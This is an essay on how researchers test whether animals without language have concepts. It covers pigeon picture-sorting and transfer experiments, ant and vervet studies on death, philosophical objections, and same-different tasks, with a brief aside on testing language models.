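# Criteria for attributing concepts to creatures without language

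## What a concept is and what a test for one can show

Most cognitive scientists use "concept" to mean a mental representation of a thing, a kind or a property that a thinker can reuse in different thoughts. The thought that trees burn and the thought that the cat is up a tree both contain the concept TREE (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). Animals can't talk, so psychologists look for signs of concepts by checking whether animals sort things reliably, extend the sorting to new cases, notice their own mistakes, and combine the parts of their thoughts in new ways. Philosophers disagree about how much this evidence would prove.

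In a widely cited experiment of this kind, reported in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) showed hungry pigeons 80 color slides a session. About half the slides included a tree or part of one, often small or off to one side. Pecking a key during these slides brought food now and then. Pecking during the others brought no food and could keep the slide on the screen longer. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions using only slides the birds had never seen. Three of the four birds had about a 90 percent chance of pecking faster at a new picture with a tree than at a new picture without one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the fourth bird, the figure was about 75 percent. At least three of the four birds correctly treated a picture of celery as a non-tree, although celery is green and leafy. The experimenters could not list any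 visual features that all the tree pictures shared.

Such a pigeon has the concept TREE only if something inside it stands for trees, and not just for a certain look that pictures of trees tend to have. The bird must also be able to use that representation for more than this one task. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, explain why the pecking doesn't establish either point. A person could learn to pick out distributors from a pile of car engine parts by their family resemblance in shape, and get very good at it, without having any idea what a distributor is. Allen and Hauser would say that this person can recognize a distributor but can't recognize something *as* a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do has a representation that doesn't depend on the shape, and could accept an odd-looking part that does the job or reject a lookalike that doesn't.

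Allen and Hauser don't deny that pigeons might have concepts; they deny that this experiment shows it. (They also write that the 1976 paper, outside its title, uses the word "concept" only about people. This is a slip: Herrnstein and colleagues do say that their experiments "demonstrated a concept involving a class of natural objects".)

### Representing and misrepresenting

A representation is an internal state whose function is to stand for something, so it can misrepresent that thing. It is hard to tell from an animal's behavior whether it has got something wrong. Allen and Hauser take an example from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who studied how ants of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to the refuse pile. The ants react to chemicals that a decaying body gives off. They will also carry out almost anything daubed with oleic acid, including a live nestmate.

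An ant that carries out a live nestmate with oleic acid on it has made a mistake if its internal state stands for dead ants, but not if the state stands for oleic acid, since the acid was there. Watching the ants carry out more nestmates won't tell you which it stands for. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants can recognize dead ants but have no concept of death. People also get fooled about death, but afterwards they change what they count as evidence of it, which requires a representation of death separate from any particular sign.

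The pigeon raises the same problem. When it pecks hard at a picture with no tree in it, the experimenters score an error, because they chose the category. Whether the bird was wrong by its own standard depends on what its internal state stands for. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one leading kind of theory answers such questions by looking at history, so that a state refers to trees if the behavior it produces became established through dealing with trees. The pigeon's whole training is on record, and its pecking became established because food came during certain pictures. On this theory, then, the bird's state might stand for pictures with trees in them, or for some visual pattern that nearly always goes with them, and neither of those is TREE.

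### Three senses of the word

Part of the disagreement about animals comes from people using "concept" for different things. Sometimes they mean the representation that refers to trees, for example, and sometimes the body of information that a thinker uses to sort trees and draw conclusions about them. Psychologists have mostly studied the information. They first looked for definitions, then for prototypes (sets of typical features, which explain why penguins seem like poor examples of birds), stored examples, and small theories about what makes a thing what it is. Children seem to use such a theory when they say that a skunk which comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. People use all of these at different times, even for the same subject, so there is no single body of information to call the concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore reserves "concept" for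 the representation, and the word has that meaning below unless an author uses it differently.

If a concept is a body of information, having one is a matter of degree. One can grant that the pigeon has some information about tree pictures and still object that it doesn't have enough. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised this kind of objection about a dog barking up a tree. He thought that to believe the cat is in the tree, the dog would need endlessly many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, reply that this shows at most that the dog lacks *our* concept of a tree. It may have its own, tied to conclusions that matter to a dog. Most people know far less about trees than a forester does, and nobody thinks they lack the concept. Davidson's point is therefore about how rich a concept is, but he needs to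 show that the dog has no concept at all.

If a concept is a representation, ignorance matters much less. People who think that arthritis can occur in muscles are badly wrong about arthritis, but they are still thinking about it. So a pigeon needn't know that trees have roots to have the concept of a tree. But the animal must be able to use the representation in thinking, and a creature can sort things very well without a representation of that kind. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they can do this without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. I think this is the most useful example in the debate, because nobody doubts that the listeners have concepts.

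The example shows that even a person can sort things reliably without having the relevant concept. Many animal researchers use "concept" in a weaker sense, often asking only whether an animal's responses generalize across a category. The pigeons plainly have a concept in that sense.

Other philosophers, such as Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, say that a concept is an ability. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) give the example of CAT, which might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. Supporters hold this view mainly because they are suspicious of mental representations. Dummett argued that if we explain someone's grasp of a word by an item in the mind, we then have to explain how the person understands the item. Critics answer that abilities alone don't explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, or what goes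 on in the mind when they do.

The ability view is attractive in the study of animals because researchers don't have to find out what a hidden state stands for. They still have to decide which abilities count. If telling trees from non-trees is enough, the pigeon has the concept TREE. But if it must also draw inferences about trees, its performance with the slides is almost no evidence that it has the concept.

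### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

Suppose someone proposes that an animal has the concept TREE if it can pass a certain test. This might be a definition, in which case having the concept is just being able to pass, and an animal that can't pass lacks it. It might be a sufficient condition, in which case every animal that passes has the concept, but an animal that fails may have it too. Or passing might only be evidence that makes it more likely the animal has the concept.

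How much a pass raises the probability that an animal has a concept depends on how often an animal without the concept would pass. Suppose an animal with the concept TREE would pass a sorting test 95 percent of the time, and an animal that sorts by look alone would pass 90 percent of the time. If you started out at 50 percent for each, a pass should move you only to about 51 percent for TREE. A better test is one that an animal sorting by look alone would probably fail.

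Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as passed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) discusses a test of self-awareness in which experimenters put a mark on an animal's forehead and watch whether it investigates the mark in a mirror. Gorillas may fail because they avoid eye contact, which they treat as a threat. Dogs also fail, but they pass a version that uses the smell of urine. These explanations matter because investigating the mark is evidence of self-awareness, not its definition. Experimenters sometimes try to avoid the issue with an operational definition, which specifies the behavior that will count as having the capacity. This makes clear exactly what they measured, but it doesn't show that the behavior and the capacity occur together.

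With a person, one can usually check a doubtful result by asking. The person who sorts distributors by shape will admit to not knowing what a distributor does. Speech is another line of evidence, though not proof, since, as Margolis and Laurence point out, a listener has to interpret what people say just as an observer has to interpret what they do. With a pigeon there is only more behavior, which may have the same uninteresting cause as the behavior that raised the doubt. So it matters a lot whether an experimenter who reports a success is treating the test as a definition of having the concept or only as evidence of having it.

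It isn't always clear whether an author is offering a definition of having a concept or only evidence for it. Colin Allen proposed a criterion based on whether animals detect and learn from their own sorting errors. He compared it to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is a good reason to suspect the owner of murder but is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a murderer. Yet in the abstract of *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) he makes a stronger claim, that error detection "can only be explained by attributing a kind of internal representation" that deserves to be called a concept. If so, error detection would be sufficient for having a concept.

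Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, argues that the comparison with socks fails because detectives know what murder is before they look at any socks, whereas nobody has a comparable prior understanding of what it is for an animal to have a concept. Allen's criterion therefore partly determines what we count as having a concept. Parellada thinks it makes most sense as a sufficient condition.

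He is right that evidence has to be evidence *for* something, but we already have some understanding of concepts to work with. Laurence and Margolis find little agreement about what counts as a concept, except that the parts of an ordinary adult's conscious beliefs do, such as the parts of the belief that the left front tire needs air. Experimenters can therefore try a test on people first, and see whether those who have a concept pass and those who lack it fail. Applying the test to pigeons then requires assuming that pigeons that pass do so for the same reason people do, which is usually what is in dispute.

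### The tests, and who can take them

Four tests are common. A systematic discrimination test measures whether an animal reliably responds one way to members of a class and another way to non-members. A transfer test measures whether the animal still does this with items it never saw in training. An error detection test checks for signs that the animal registers its own wrong classifications without being told. A recombination test checks whether the animal can reuse the elements of one thought in others, an ability the philosopher Gareth Evans considered necessary for having concepts at all. The pigeons in the tree experiment took and passed the discrimination and transfer tests.

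Some philosophers think that concepts require language, so no test could show that an animal has them. Davidson argued for this view by claiming that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Robert Brandom argues that a thermostat responds reliably to cold but lacks the concept of cold, because it does not grasp what follows from something's being cold or what would count against it. He thinks that only creatures who can give and ask for reasons have that grasp.

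Brandom is right that having a concept takes more than reliable detection, but it doesn't follow that it takes speech. Laurence and Margolis describe western scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. Unlike a thermostat, the jays combine what they have learned about how fast each food spoils with where and when they hid it, and they go back for the foods they prefer only while these are still good. Plenty of people also seldom discuss their reasons for applying a word, and nobody concludes that they have no concepts.

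Researchers have also given such tests to language models, which, unlike pigeons, use language fluently. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, first on large amounts of text and then usually on answering questions and carrying out tasks. After training the weights ordinarily stay fixed, so what a user tells the model affects its answer only as part of the prompt, the text it receives as input. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text from which it predicts the next. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which becomes part of the input too. If a person who had just sorted a pile of engine parts could explain what a distributor does, that would usually settle whether they had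 the concept. A model can give the same explanation, but it learned from text in which people had already explained it, so a correct explanation may have a different cause in the model than in a mechanic.

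## Telling one kind of thing from another

To test whether an animal discriminates systematically, experimenters give it two ways of responding, reward the right one, and continue until it reaches a target score. In *Capacity and Limits of Associative Memory in Pigeons* (Cook, Levison and colleagues, 2005), for example, a picture appeared on a screen, the pigeon pecked it a few times, and lights came on in two food hoppers, one on each side. The bird chose by putting its head into a hopper. The correct hopper gave food for 2.4 seconds. After a wrong choice, the light went off for five seconds, and then the same picture came back until the bird got it right. The experimenters left these repeats out of the score.

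A bird counted as having mastered a set of 30 pictures once it chose correctly on 85 percent of trials in two consecutive sessions. A guessing bird would average 50 percent, and would get 85 percent of a session's 60 trials right less than once in ten million sessions. The score therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't show how the bird told the pictures apart.

The best argument for the test is that a concept's most basic function is to sort things. The concept TREE applies to trees and not to other things, so if an animal treated trees exactly like everything else in every situation, nothing in its behavior would suggest that it had the concept. In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Allen makes discrimination the first of his three conditions and requires only that the animal tell some members of the class from some non-members. This weak requirement is sensible, because people also sort badly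 with concepts they plainly have. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still think about elms.

In *Animal concepts*, a short comment on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of concepts, Allen (1998) asks whether classical conditioning already involves having simple concepts. Classical conditioning is the kind of learning by which a dog comes to salivate at a bell that regularly precedes food. If conditioning does involve concepts, then nearly every animal has them, and a sorting test shows little more than that an animal can learn. Most philosophers who write about animal concepts think that having one takes more than conditioning or sorting, and the experiments on sorting give them good reasons.

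### Memory, familiarity and single features

Vaughan and Greene (1984) randomly divided 320 slides into 160 that brought food and 160 that didn't. Their pigeons learned to tell the two groups apart, and they still remembered some slides from a smaller set two years later. Nothing in the pictures set the rewarded slides apart as a group, so the birds must have learned them individually. Although the birds discriminated systematically, the only "kind" they had learned to recognize was slides that bring food.

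Cook and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show how many slides the birds knew, because Vaughan and Greene compared rates of pecking, and a bird could beat chance on that measure after memorizing far fewer than 320. To get a number, Cook and colleagues trained two pigeons for more than 700 sessions over three years. They assigned each picture to the left or right hopper at random, and whenever a bird mastered a new set, they added that set to the pool of old pictures. By the end, the pools held 1,825 and 1,648 pictures, and the birds were choosing correctly about three times in four.

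Suppose a bird remembers a fraction *p* of the pictures, always chooses correctly on those, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* equals twice the accuracy minus one. The bird with 1,825 pictures scored 73 percent, which gives a *p* of 0.46, or about 840 pictures. Cook and colleagues' estimates, averaged over the last 150 sessions, were 822 for this bird and 845 for the other. They note that a larger number of partly remembered pictures would produce the same scores.

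A pigeon can memorize several hundred photographs individually. A perfect score at sorting the training photographs into trees and non-trees is therefore no evidence that the bird has noticed anything the trees have in common, so experimenters also test with new photographs, as Herrnstein and colleagues did.

Animals can also sort things by familiarity. In *Long-term Retention of Many Visual Patterns by Pigeons* (1989), von Fersen and Delius showed pigeons pairs of small geometric shapes. One shape in each pair came from a group of 100 that brought food, and the other came from a group of 625 that didn't. Three birds took between 162 and 224 sessions to learn to choose correctly 80 percent of the time. The experimenters dropped a fourth because it rarely responded, so its results don't show whether it could tell the shapes apart.

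The experimenters then put new shapes into some of the pairs. When a new shape replaced the unrewarded one, the birds scored 86 percent, against 78 percent on ordinary trials, which suggests that they were partly choosing whichever shape looked more familiar. The rewarded group was much smaller, so by the end of training each of its shapes came up about six times as often as each unrewarded shape. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because when a new shape replaced the rewarded one, the birds still avoided the unrewarded shape about 77 percent of the time, although it was now the more familiar of the two. They had apparently memorized most of the 625 shapes as well. When both shapes were new, the birds scored 51 percent, so they weren't using an accidental cue in the apparatus.

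Even when pictures belong to a real category, pigeons may in many cases sort them by details that have nothing to do with it, according to *Avian Visual Cognition*, a collection of reviews of research on how birds see. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, reviewed studies of animal learning and found that animals often sort things by one dominant dimension, such as size, color or texture. Psychologists have usually taken this pattern in people to show that they are following a rule they could put into words, and have taken sorting by overall similarity to show a simpler, more automatic process. A pigeon that sorts by color alone presumably has no rule in words, so the same pattern can come from explicit reasoning in a person and from something much simpler in a bird.

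### Ants and their dead

An animal can also sort an important natural kind almost perfectly by responding to a single cue. Ants that carry out their dead respond to the smell of oleic acid, and in an ordinary nest only dead ants smell of it. The ants make mistakes only when an experimenter separates the smell from death, for example by daubing a live nestmate with the acid.

Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, observes that the ants don't infer from a live nestmate's movement that it isn't dead. She describes a similar case in rats, which bury dead rats in response to two chemicals that decaying carcasses give off. Rats will also bury anesthetized rats, and even pieces of wood, if an experimenter sprinkles them with either chemical.

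Monsó mentions recent evidence that other chemicals also prompt ants to remove corpses. A second chemical could just be a second trigger, so this doesn't by itself show that ants have a concept of death, even though people also recognize death by several signs. Stronger evidence would be an ant weighing one sign against another, for example by leaving a nestmate daubed with one of the chemicals alone because it was walking around.

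Removing corpses probably protects ants from disease, as burial protects people, and Allen and Hauser accept that natural selection may explain both. But selection can favor a behavior whatever mechanism produces it, so the usefulness of removing corpses doesn't show whether ants have a concept of death. Allen and Hauser suggest that a concept is useful when the signs of a thing vary, so that an animal needs to adjust quickly. In an ant's normal surroundings, oleic acid is a good enough sign of death that the ant doesn't need a concept of it.

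Allen and Hauser therefore look for a representation that doesn't depend on any one perceptual cue. An animal with such a representation of death should be able to learn of a death in various ways and use the information in various situations. It should also be able to change what it counts as evidence of death, as people did when resuscitation became common and they stopped treating a missing pulse as conclusive, though still as evidence.

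They make this demand only for concepts like TREE, DISTRIBUTOR and DEATH, which involve more than how a thing looks or smells. They set aside RED and SQUARE, which are closer to perception. A sorting test is probably closer to sufficient for those, though the example of /r/ and /l/ suggests that it may not be enough even there.

### Two proposed experiments

Allen and Hauser described two thought experiments to show what evidence of a concept of death would look like. In the first, experimenters use a hidden speaker to play a vervet monkey mother a recording of her infant's distress call a few days after the infant has died. Vervet mothers recognize their own infants' calls and normally look toward them. In the second, experimenters give one member of a group a drug that makes it unconscious and weakens its vital signs, so that the others treat it as dead. Some time after it wakes up, the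 experimenters drug it again, and later they drug a different animal.

| Experiment | Result | How Allen and Hauser would interpret it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded call | The mother looks toward the speaker, as she did when the infant was alive | No evidence for or against a concept of death |
| Recorded call | She becomes agitated or starts searching | Either she thinks the infant is nearby, or she is surprised because she knew it was gone |
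| Recorded call | She doesn't respond | The best evidence that she recognizes the loss as final, if she heard the call |
| Drugged animal | The others react the same way every time | Evidence against a concept: they don't distinguish death from its signs |
| Drugged animal | They change their reaction to both animals | The strongest evidence for a concept |
| Drugged animal | They change their reaction only to the first animal | Unclear: they may think that this animal is faking, or they may lack the concept |

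The experiment with the recorded call has a serious weakness because both agitation and silence could count as evidence that the animal has the concept. Allen and Hauser propose to interpret agitation by comparing a mother who saw a leopard carry her infant off with another female who knows only that the infant is no longer around. If only the mother is startled, she probably wasn't expecting to hear the infant again. But her reaction might show only that she thought of the infant as missing.

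The mother's silence fits better with her thinking that her infant is dead than that it is missing. Infant vervets are rarely away from the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who thought hers was missing ought to go and look. But she might also be silent because she is busy, has mistaken the call for another infant's, or has lost the habit of responding, though Allen and Hauser assume that her response would change too quickly for habit to explain it.

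The drug experiment is better because it can produce evidence that an animal lacks a concept as well as evidence that it has one. But an animal could still change its reaction by learning a simple association, such as that bodies that look this way tend to get up again. Allen and Hauser therefore add a control that checks whether the group still reacts normally to a death when it has further evidence, such as having seen the animal killed. An animal that passed would be discounting the unreliable sign while still responding to others, which the ants apparently can't do.

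Monsó objects to both experiments. She considers it unethical to deceive a bereaved mother in this way. She also doubts that any drug can imitate the coldness, stillness and stiffness of a corpse. And she points out that an experiment in which the drugged animal wakes up can't show whether the others understand that death is permanent. On her account, a minimal concept of death requires an animal to expect certain beings to do what living things do, and to grasp that a dead one doesn't do these things and never will again. The animal needn't know that every living thing dies, or that it will die itself.

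She is right that the drug experiment wouldn't show that an animal understands permanence. But Allen and Hauser say their experiments can't establish exactly what an animal's concept refers to. If a group learned to discount one sign of death while still relying on others, that would be good evidence that the animals had some concept, even if that concept fell short of DEATH.

Monsó would instead combine observations of wild animals with a test using a device that gives food until it visibly and permanently breaks. An animal that understood this would look for food elsewhere. She admits that the test would show only that the animal can grasp loss of function and permanence, not that it applies them to the dead. The test would also have to rule out the possibility that the animal simply gave up after a few unrewarded tries.

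Some monkey mothers carry a dead infant in the mouth or by one hand, which they would not do with a live one. This may mean that they notice a difference even though they keep carrying the body. Their behavior is more flexible than the ants', but Monsó warns that no single observation of this kind is evidence of a concept of death.

### Does "animal concept" have a clear meaning?

All of this assumes that we know what it would be for an animal to have a concept. In *Animal Concepts: Content and Discontent* (1994), the psychologists Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes denied that we know this. They argued that nobody has managed to separate the idea of a concept from that of a natural language such as English, so it isn't clear what researchers are claiming when they attribute concepts to animals without a natural language. Aguilera's *Conceptos Animales* (2011) explains their argument in detail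 and replies to it.

Chater and Heyes consider three theories of human concepts. According to the first, concepts are definitions. They think this theory is about how words relate to an inner language of thought, so it can't apply to animals without words. According to the second, a concept is a set of stored examples. The nearest thing in animal research is stimulus generalization, in which an animal responds to a new stimulus because it resembles ones paired with a reward. But then only a shared response or reward holds the stored examples together, which doesn't explain how someone can think of one thing as a dog, a mammal and a living thing, and draw different conclusions from each.

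According to the third theory, concepts are prototypes. Chater and Heyes admit that an animal could have a prototype without language, but they object that no experiment could distinguish an animal's prototype from stimulus generalization, which doesn't require concepts.

Aguilera replies that these theories describe how concepts are structured in the human mind, not what a creature must be able to do to have any. Since people use several such structures, she follows the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf in holding that something is a concept because of the role it plays in thinking. An animal's prototype would therefore be a concept if the animal could combine it with others, draw inferences with it, and use it without a prompt from its surroundings. However, the philosopher Edouard Machery concludes from much the same evidence that psychologists should stop using the word "concept".

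Fitch, a biologist who studies the evolution of language, argues instead that a defining feature of human language is its ability to represent and recombine concepts, so researchers should look for its origins in how animals think rather than in how they communicate. If he is right, concepts came before words and can't depend on them. But Chater and Heyes would probably say that he assumes concepts can be separated from language, which is what they want shown.

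Aguilera's reply shows that "animal concept" can have a clear meaning, but it doesn't answer Chater and Heyes's complaint about experiments, which is reasonable where sorting is concerned. Herrnstein's pigeons only pecked at the tree pictures, and a prototype of trees would produce much the same pecking as generalization from the rewarded pictures. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to find the birds using the category for something other than the response that had earned them food.

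## Extending a category to new instances and to relations

A pigeon that had only memorized its training photographs should do no better than chance on new ones. If it passes this transfer test, it must have learned something that applies beyond the training photographs.

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland made the test famous in 1964. Huber's *Visual Categorization in Pigeons* describes their design. In each session a pigeon saw 40 slides with people and 40 without, in mixed order, and over the whole experiment it saw more than 1,200. As in the later experiment with trees, only pecking at slides in the category brought food. The people were alone or in groups, dressed or undressed, standing, sitting or lying down. The birds learned to peck often at slides with people and to leave the others alone, and they did the same with slides they had never seen. They also learned fast. Lea and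 Wills report that pigeons in their own laboratory typically need 5 to 30 sessions of 80 trials for this kind of task.

Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that the birds already had a general concept of a human being when the experiment began. Huber considers this premature, because a transfer test rules out an explanation only if that explanation predicts failure on the new items. A bird that had only memorized the training slides would fail, but one that relied on backgrounds could still succeed if the new slides with people had the same sorts of backgrounds as the old ones. Greene repeated the experiment in 1983 and found that her birds had learned about the people, but that irrelevant background features also influenced their pecking.

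The 1976 study by Herrnstein and colleagues included two experiments besides the one with trees. In one, the pigeons had to pick out pictures with water in them, from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles. In the other, they had to pick out pictures of one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. At least three of the four birds in that experiment correctly rejected a picture of her husband wearing her scarf and another of a different woman in her apartment, so they weren't simply looking for her clothes or furniture. But at least three wrongly accepted a picture of her child, who sometimes appeared next to her in the pictures that brought food. One would expect this mistake if the birds had partly learned what tends to appear with her.

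### Scoring by rank

The pigeons pecked at very different speeds, and some sped up or slowed down during a session, so Herrnstein and colleagues scored them by rank. They took every pair of one picture with a tree and one without, and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the bird had pecked faster at the picture with the tree. They called this fraction ρ (rho).

Suppose a bird pecks 50, 30 and 12 times a minute at three pictures with trees, and 20, 8 and 2 times a minute at three pictures without. Pairing each picture with trees with each picture without gives nine pairs. The bird pecks faster at the picture with trees in eight of them, all except the pair with rates of 12 and 20. This count is a standard statistic called the Mann–Whitney *U*, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives ρ, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89. A bird that pecked without regard to trees would average 0.5,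 and a perfect score is 1.

If the bird pecked twice as fast at everything, ρ would stay the same. This makes it easy to compare birds, but ρ isn't the percentage of pictures that a bird got right. A bird that pecked fast at every picture, and only slightly faster at those with trees, would get a perfect score. So a high ρ shows that the bird's pecking depends on whether a picture contains a tree, but not that the bird treats the other pictures as a separate class.

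The experimenters also had to make sure that the birds weren't using the food to tell which pictures were which. Once a picture has brought food, a bird has good reason to keep pecking at it, whatever it shows, so the experimenters counted only the pecks before the first food arrived.

When the pigeons saw new pictures, their average ρ was 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman. Trees may not be easier for pigeons, since the photographer may just have taken clearer pictures of them. The birds did clearly better than chance in 103 of 108 sessions with new pictures. They also did about as well on new pictures as in training sessions that mixed old and new ones, so they were relying little on memory for particular slides.

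In another check, the experimenters chose 80 new pictures per experiment that looked easy to them and 80 that looked hard. For 9 of the 11 birds, performance on the hard pictures fell to about chance. This is good evidence that the birds were using what was in the pictures, because birds relying on, say, the sound of the equipment would have done no worse on the hard pictures than on any others. Some birds also did unusually well on the easy pictures, which suggests that pigeons and people find roughly the same pictures difficult.

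### Is transfer just similarity?

A rival explanation is that the pigeons peck at new pictures because they look like old pictures that brought food. In its simplest version, all tree pictures share some visible element. Herrnstein and colleagues doubted this version because a picture didn't need to show anything green, leafy, woody or branching for the birds to treat it as a tree. They suggested that the birds used combinations of features, none of them necessary or sufficient. For example, if a picture contained green, the green should be on the leaves.

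This rules out a single shared feature but not similarity, because a new tree picture could share some features with one training picture and others with another. The experimenters' inability to list the features by looking also doesn't prove much. In research from 1999 that Lea and Wills discuss, pigeons learned to tell male faces from female ones, and a single dimension, texture, explained most of their choices. People looking at the same photographs would probably not have guessed that texture was the cue.

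*Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Soto and Wasserman built from this idea. In the model, each picture consists of many elements, some shared by most members of a category and others found in only one picture. After each trial, the bird strengthens the link between the elements it saw and the response it made, in proportion to how much better the outcome was than it expected. No part of the model represents a category itself, such as cats or trees.

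A simplified version shows why this would produce transfer. Suppose each training picture of a cat contains one element shared by all cat pictures and one unique to that picture. The shared element gains strength on every cat trial, but a unique element gains strength only when its picture appears. With *n* pictures shown equally often, the shared element ends up *n* times as strong as each unique one. Training continues until the two elements in a picture together predict the food fully, so the shared element ends up with *n*/(*n* + 1) of the total strength. A new cat picture contains the shared element but none of the unique ones from training, so the animal responds to it at that fraction of full strength.

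In an experiment by Bhatt, described in *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008), pigeons sorted photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys, so guessing would score 25 percent. Every bird had the same number of training trials per day, but some saw a single photograph per category repeatedly, while others saw 4 or 12 different ones per category.

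| Training photographs per category | Days to reach 70 percent correct | Score on new photographs | Strength of response to a new picture in the simplified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 27 percent | 0.50 |
| 4 | 11 | 45 percent | 0.80 |
| 12 | 22 | 62 percent | 0.92 |

More training photographs made the task harder to learn but improved transfer, as the model predicts. The numbers don't match closely. With one photograph per category, the birds showed almost no transfer, whereas the simplified model predicts transfer at half strength. This gap is not surprising, because two real photographs of cats share only some of their elements, and cats share elements with chairs too. Zentall and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation for the improvement: a bird that remembers more photographs is more likely to remember one that resembles the new picture. Both explanations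 rely only on how the pictures look.

Remembering particular pictures helps pigeons categorize photographs, but they can also categorize photographs they have never seen. In another experiment with four categories, the researchers used 2,000 photographs and never repeated one. In the last 10 of 50 sessions, the birds chose correctly 70 percent of the time. When other pigeons alternated between a repeated set and new photographs, they reached 85 percent on the repeated set and 66 percent on the new ones.

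Evidence also suggests that animals find members of a category similar before being rewarded for grouping them. Sands, Lincoln and Wright trained rhesus monkeys to move a lever one way if two pictures in a row were identical and another way if they weren't. The training never rewarded the monkeys for treating an apple and an orange as alike, but they were more likely to mistake two different fruits for the same picture than to mistake a fruit for a tree. They also confused monkey faces with human faces, and trees with flowers, relatively often.

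Together, these results make similarity the best explanation of most transfer between photographs. It explains why transfer is imperfect, why it improves with more examples, and why some categories are easy to learn. Much of human categorization also relies on similarity, so this seems a weak reason to deny that the pigeons have a concept. Cats look more like each other than like chairs, and this surely helps children to learn the word "cat". People also transfer better after training on more examples. *Categorization* (Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) reviews the main theories of how people categorize, which include comparison with stored examples and with a prototype. Psychologists apply the same theories to animals.

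However, people use categories for inference as well as recognition, a distinction Lupyan (2026) draws in *Categorization*. Recognizing something as a cat lets a person infer that it has a liver, whether or not it looks much like other cats. The transfer tests described so far measure recognition. Even if similarity explains recognition equally well in pigeons and people, the inferences people make may mean that they have a concept pigeons lack.

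### Herrnstein's five levels

In 1990 Herrnstein arranged these abilities in order of increasing abstraction:

1. **Discrimination.** The animal tells one stimulus from another.
2. **Categorization by rote.** It gives the same response to every item on a list, each of which it has learned separately.
3. **Open-ended categorization.** It extends the response to new items that resemble the old ones.
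4. **Concepts.** What it learns about some members carries over to others by more than their similarity would explain.
5. **Abstract relations.** It responds to how items are related, such as whether they are the same, whatever the items are.

A bird that learns arbitrary groups of slides is at the second level, and the birds that sorted new tree pictures reached at least the third. Herrnstein's fourth level requires more than he and his colleagues required for a "concept" in 1976, when sorting new pictures was enough.

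Huber matches the middle three levels to theories of human categorization: rote learning to stored examples, open-ended categorization to learned features, and concepts to prototypes. He says the match isn't perfect, and the last pairing is the weakest. An animal could compare new items with a prototype and still rely entirely on similarity, which would leave it at the third level.

To find out whether an animal has reached the fourth level, experimenters need to change what some members of a category mean and see whether the animal changes its response to the rest. *Evidence for a Numerosity Category that is Based on Abstract Qualities*, a study of a dolphin's ability to tell "few" from "many", describes a method for this that Lea first proposed. The experimenter reverses the rewards, so that the items that used to bring food no longer do and the others now do. An animal that has learned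 each item separately has to relearn each one, but an animal that treats the items as a group could learn from a few of them that the rule has changed, and switch its response to the others before seeing them under the new rule.

In 1988, William Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20 and rewarded pigeons for responding to only one set. He then repeatedly reversed which set was rewarded. After many reversals, the pigeons began to switch their responses to the remaining slides after seeing only a few. Similarity can't explain this, because the slides within a set were no more alike than slides from different sets.

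The slides in each set did share a history, since they had always brought food on the same days. The birds may have learned that when some of these slides bring food, certain others do too. This is still association, but it links the slides to one another as well as to food, and the birds used that link to correctly predict the new value of slides before they had experienced it. Vaughan's result is therefore better evidence for a concept than sorting new tree pictures is, even though what the birds learned was of no use outside the experiment. The main limitation of the experiment is that the birds only pecked for food, so it provides little evidence about whether they could use the grouping in any other way.

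### Same and different

At Herrnstein's fifth level, the animal can't succeed by comparing new items with old ones. Two identical shoes and two identical cups are both examples of sameness, but shoes don't look like cups. In a same-different task, an animal sees two or more items and has to respond one way if they are the same and another if they differ. The experimenter then tests it with new items.

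In relational matching, the animal sees a sample pair and has to choose another pair with the same relation. If the sample is AA, where each letter stands for a picture, the right choice is BB, not CD. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. No picture in the correct pair appears in the sample, so the animal has to match the relations. Psychologists often treat this as a simple form of analogy.

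David Premack reported in 1983 that only chimpanzees with language training could do either same-different or relational matching tasks. Other animals have since done both. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) lists parrots (including Alex), dolphins, baboons and pigeons among the animals that have passed same-different tasks with only two items. Chimpanzees with no language training but some experience of using tokens as symbols have passed relational matching with pairs, and so have three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training.

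Pigeons usually need a lot of training before they will apply the relation to new pictures. According to Pusch and colleagues, pigeons that worked every day with 152 pairs, drawn from 232 pictures, transferred the relation, but pigeons trained on a much smaller set did not. With few pictures, a bird can memorize what to do with each pair without learning the relation, so its failure on new pictures doesn't show that it can't learn the relation.

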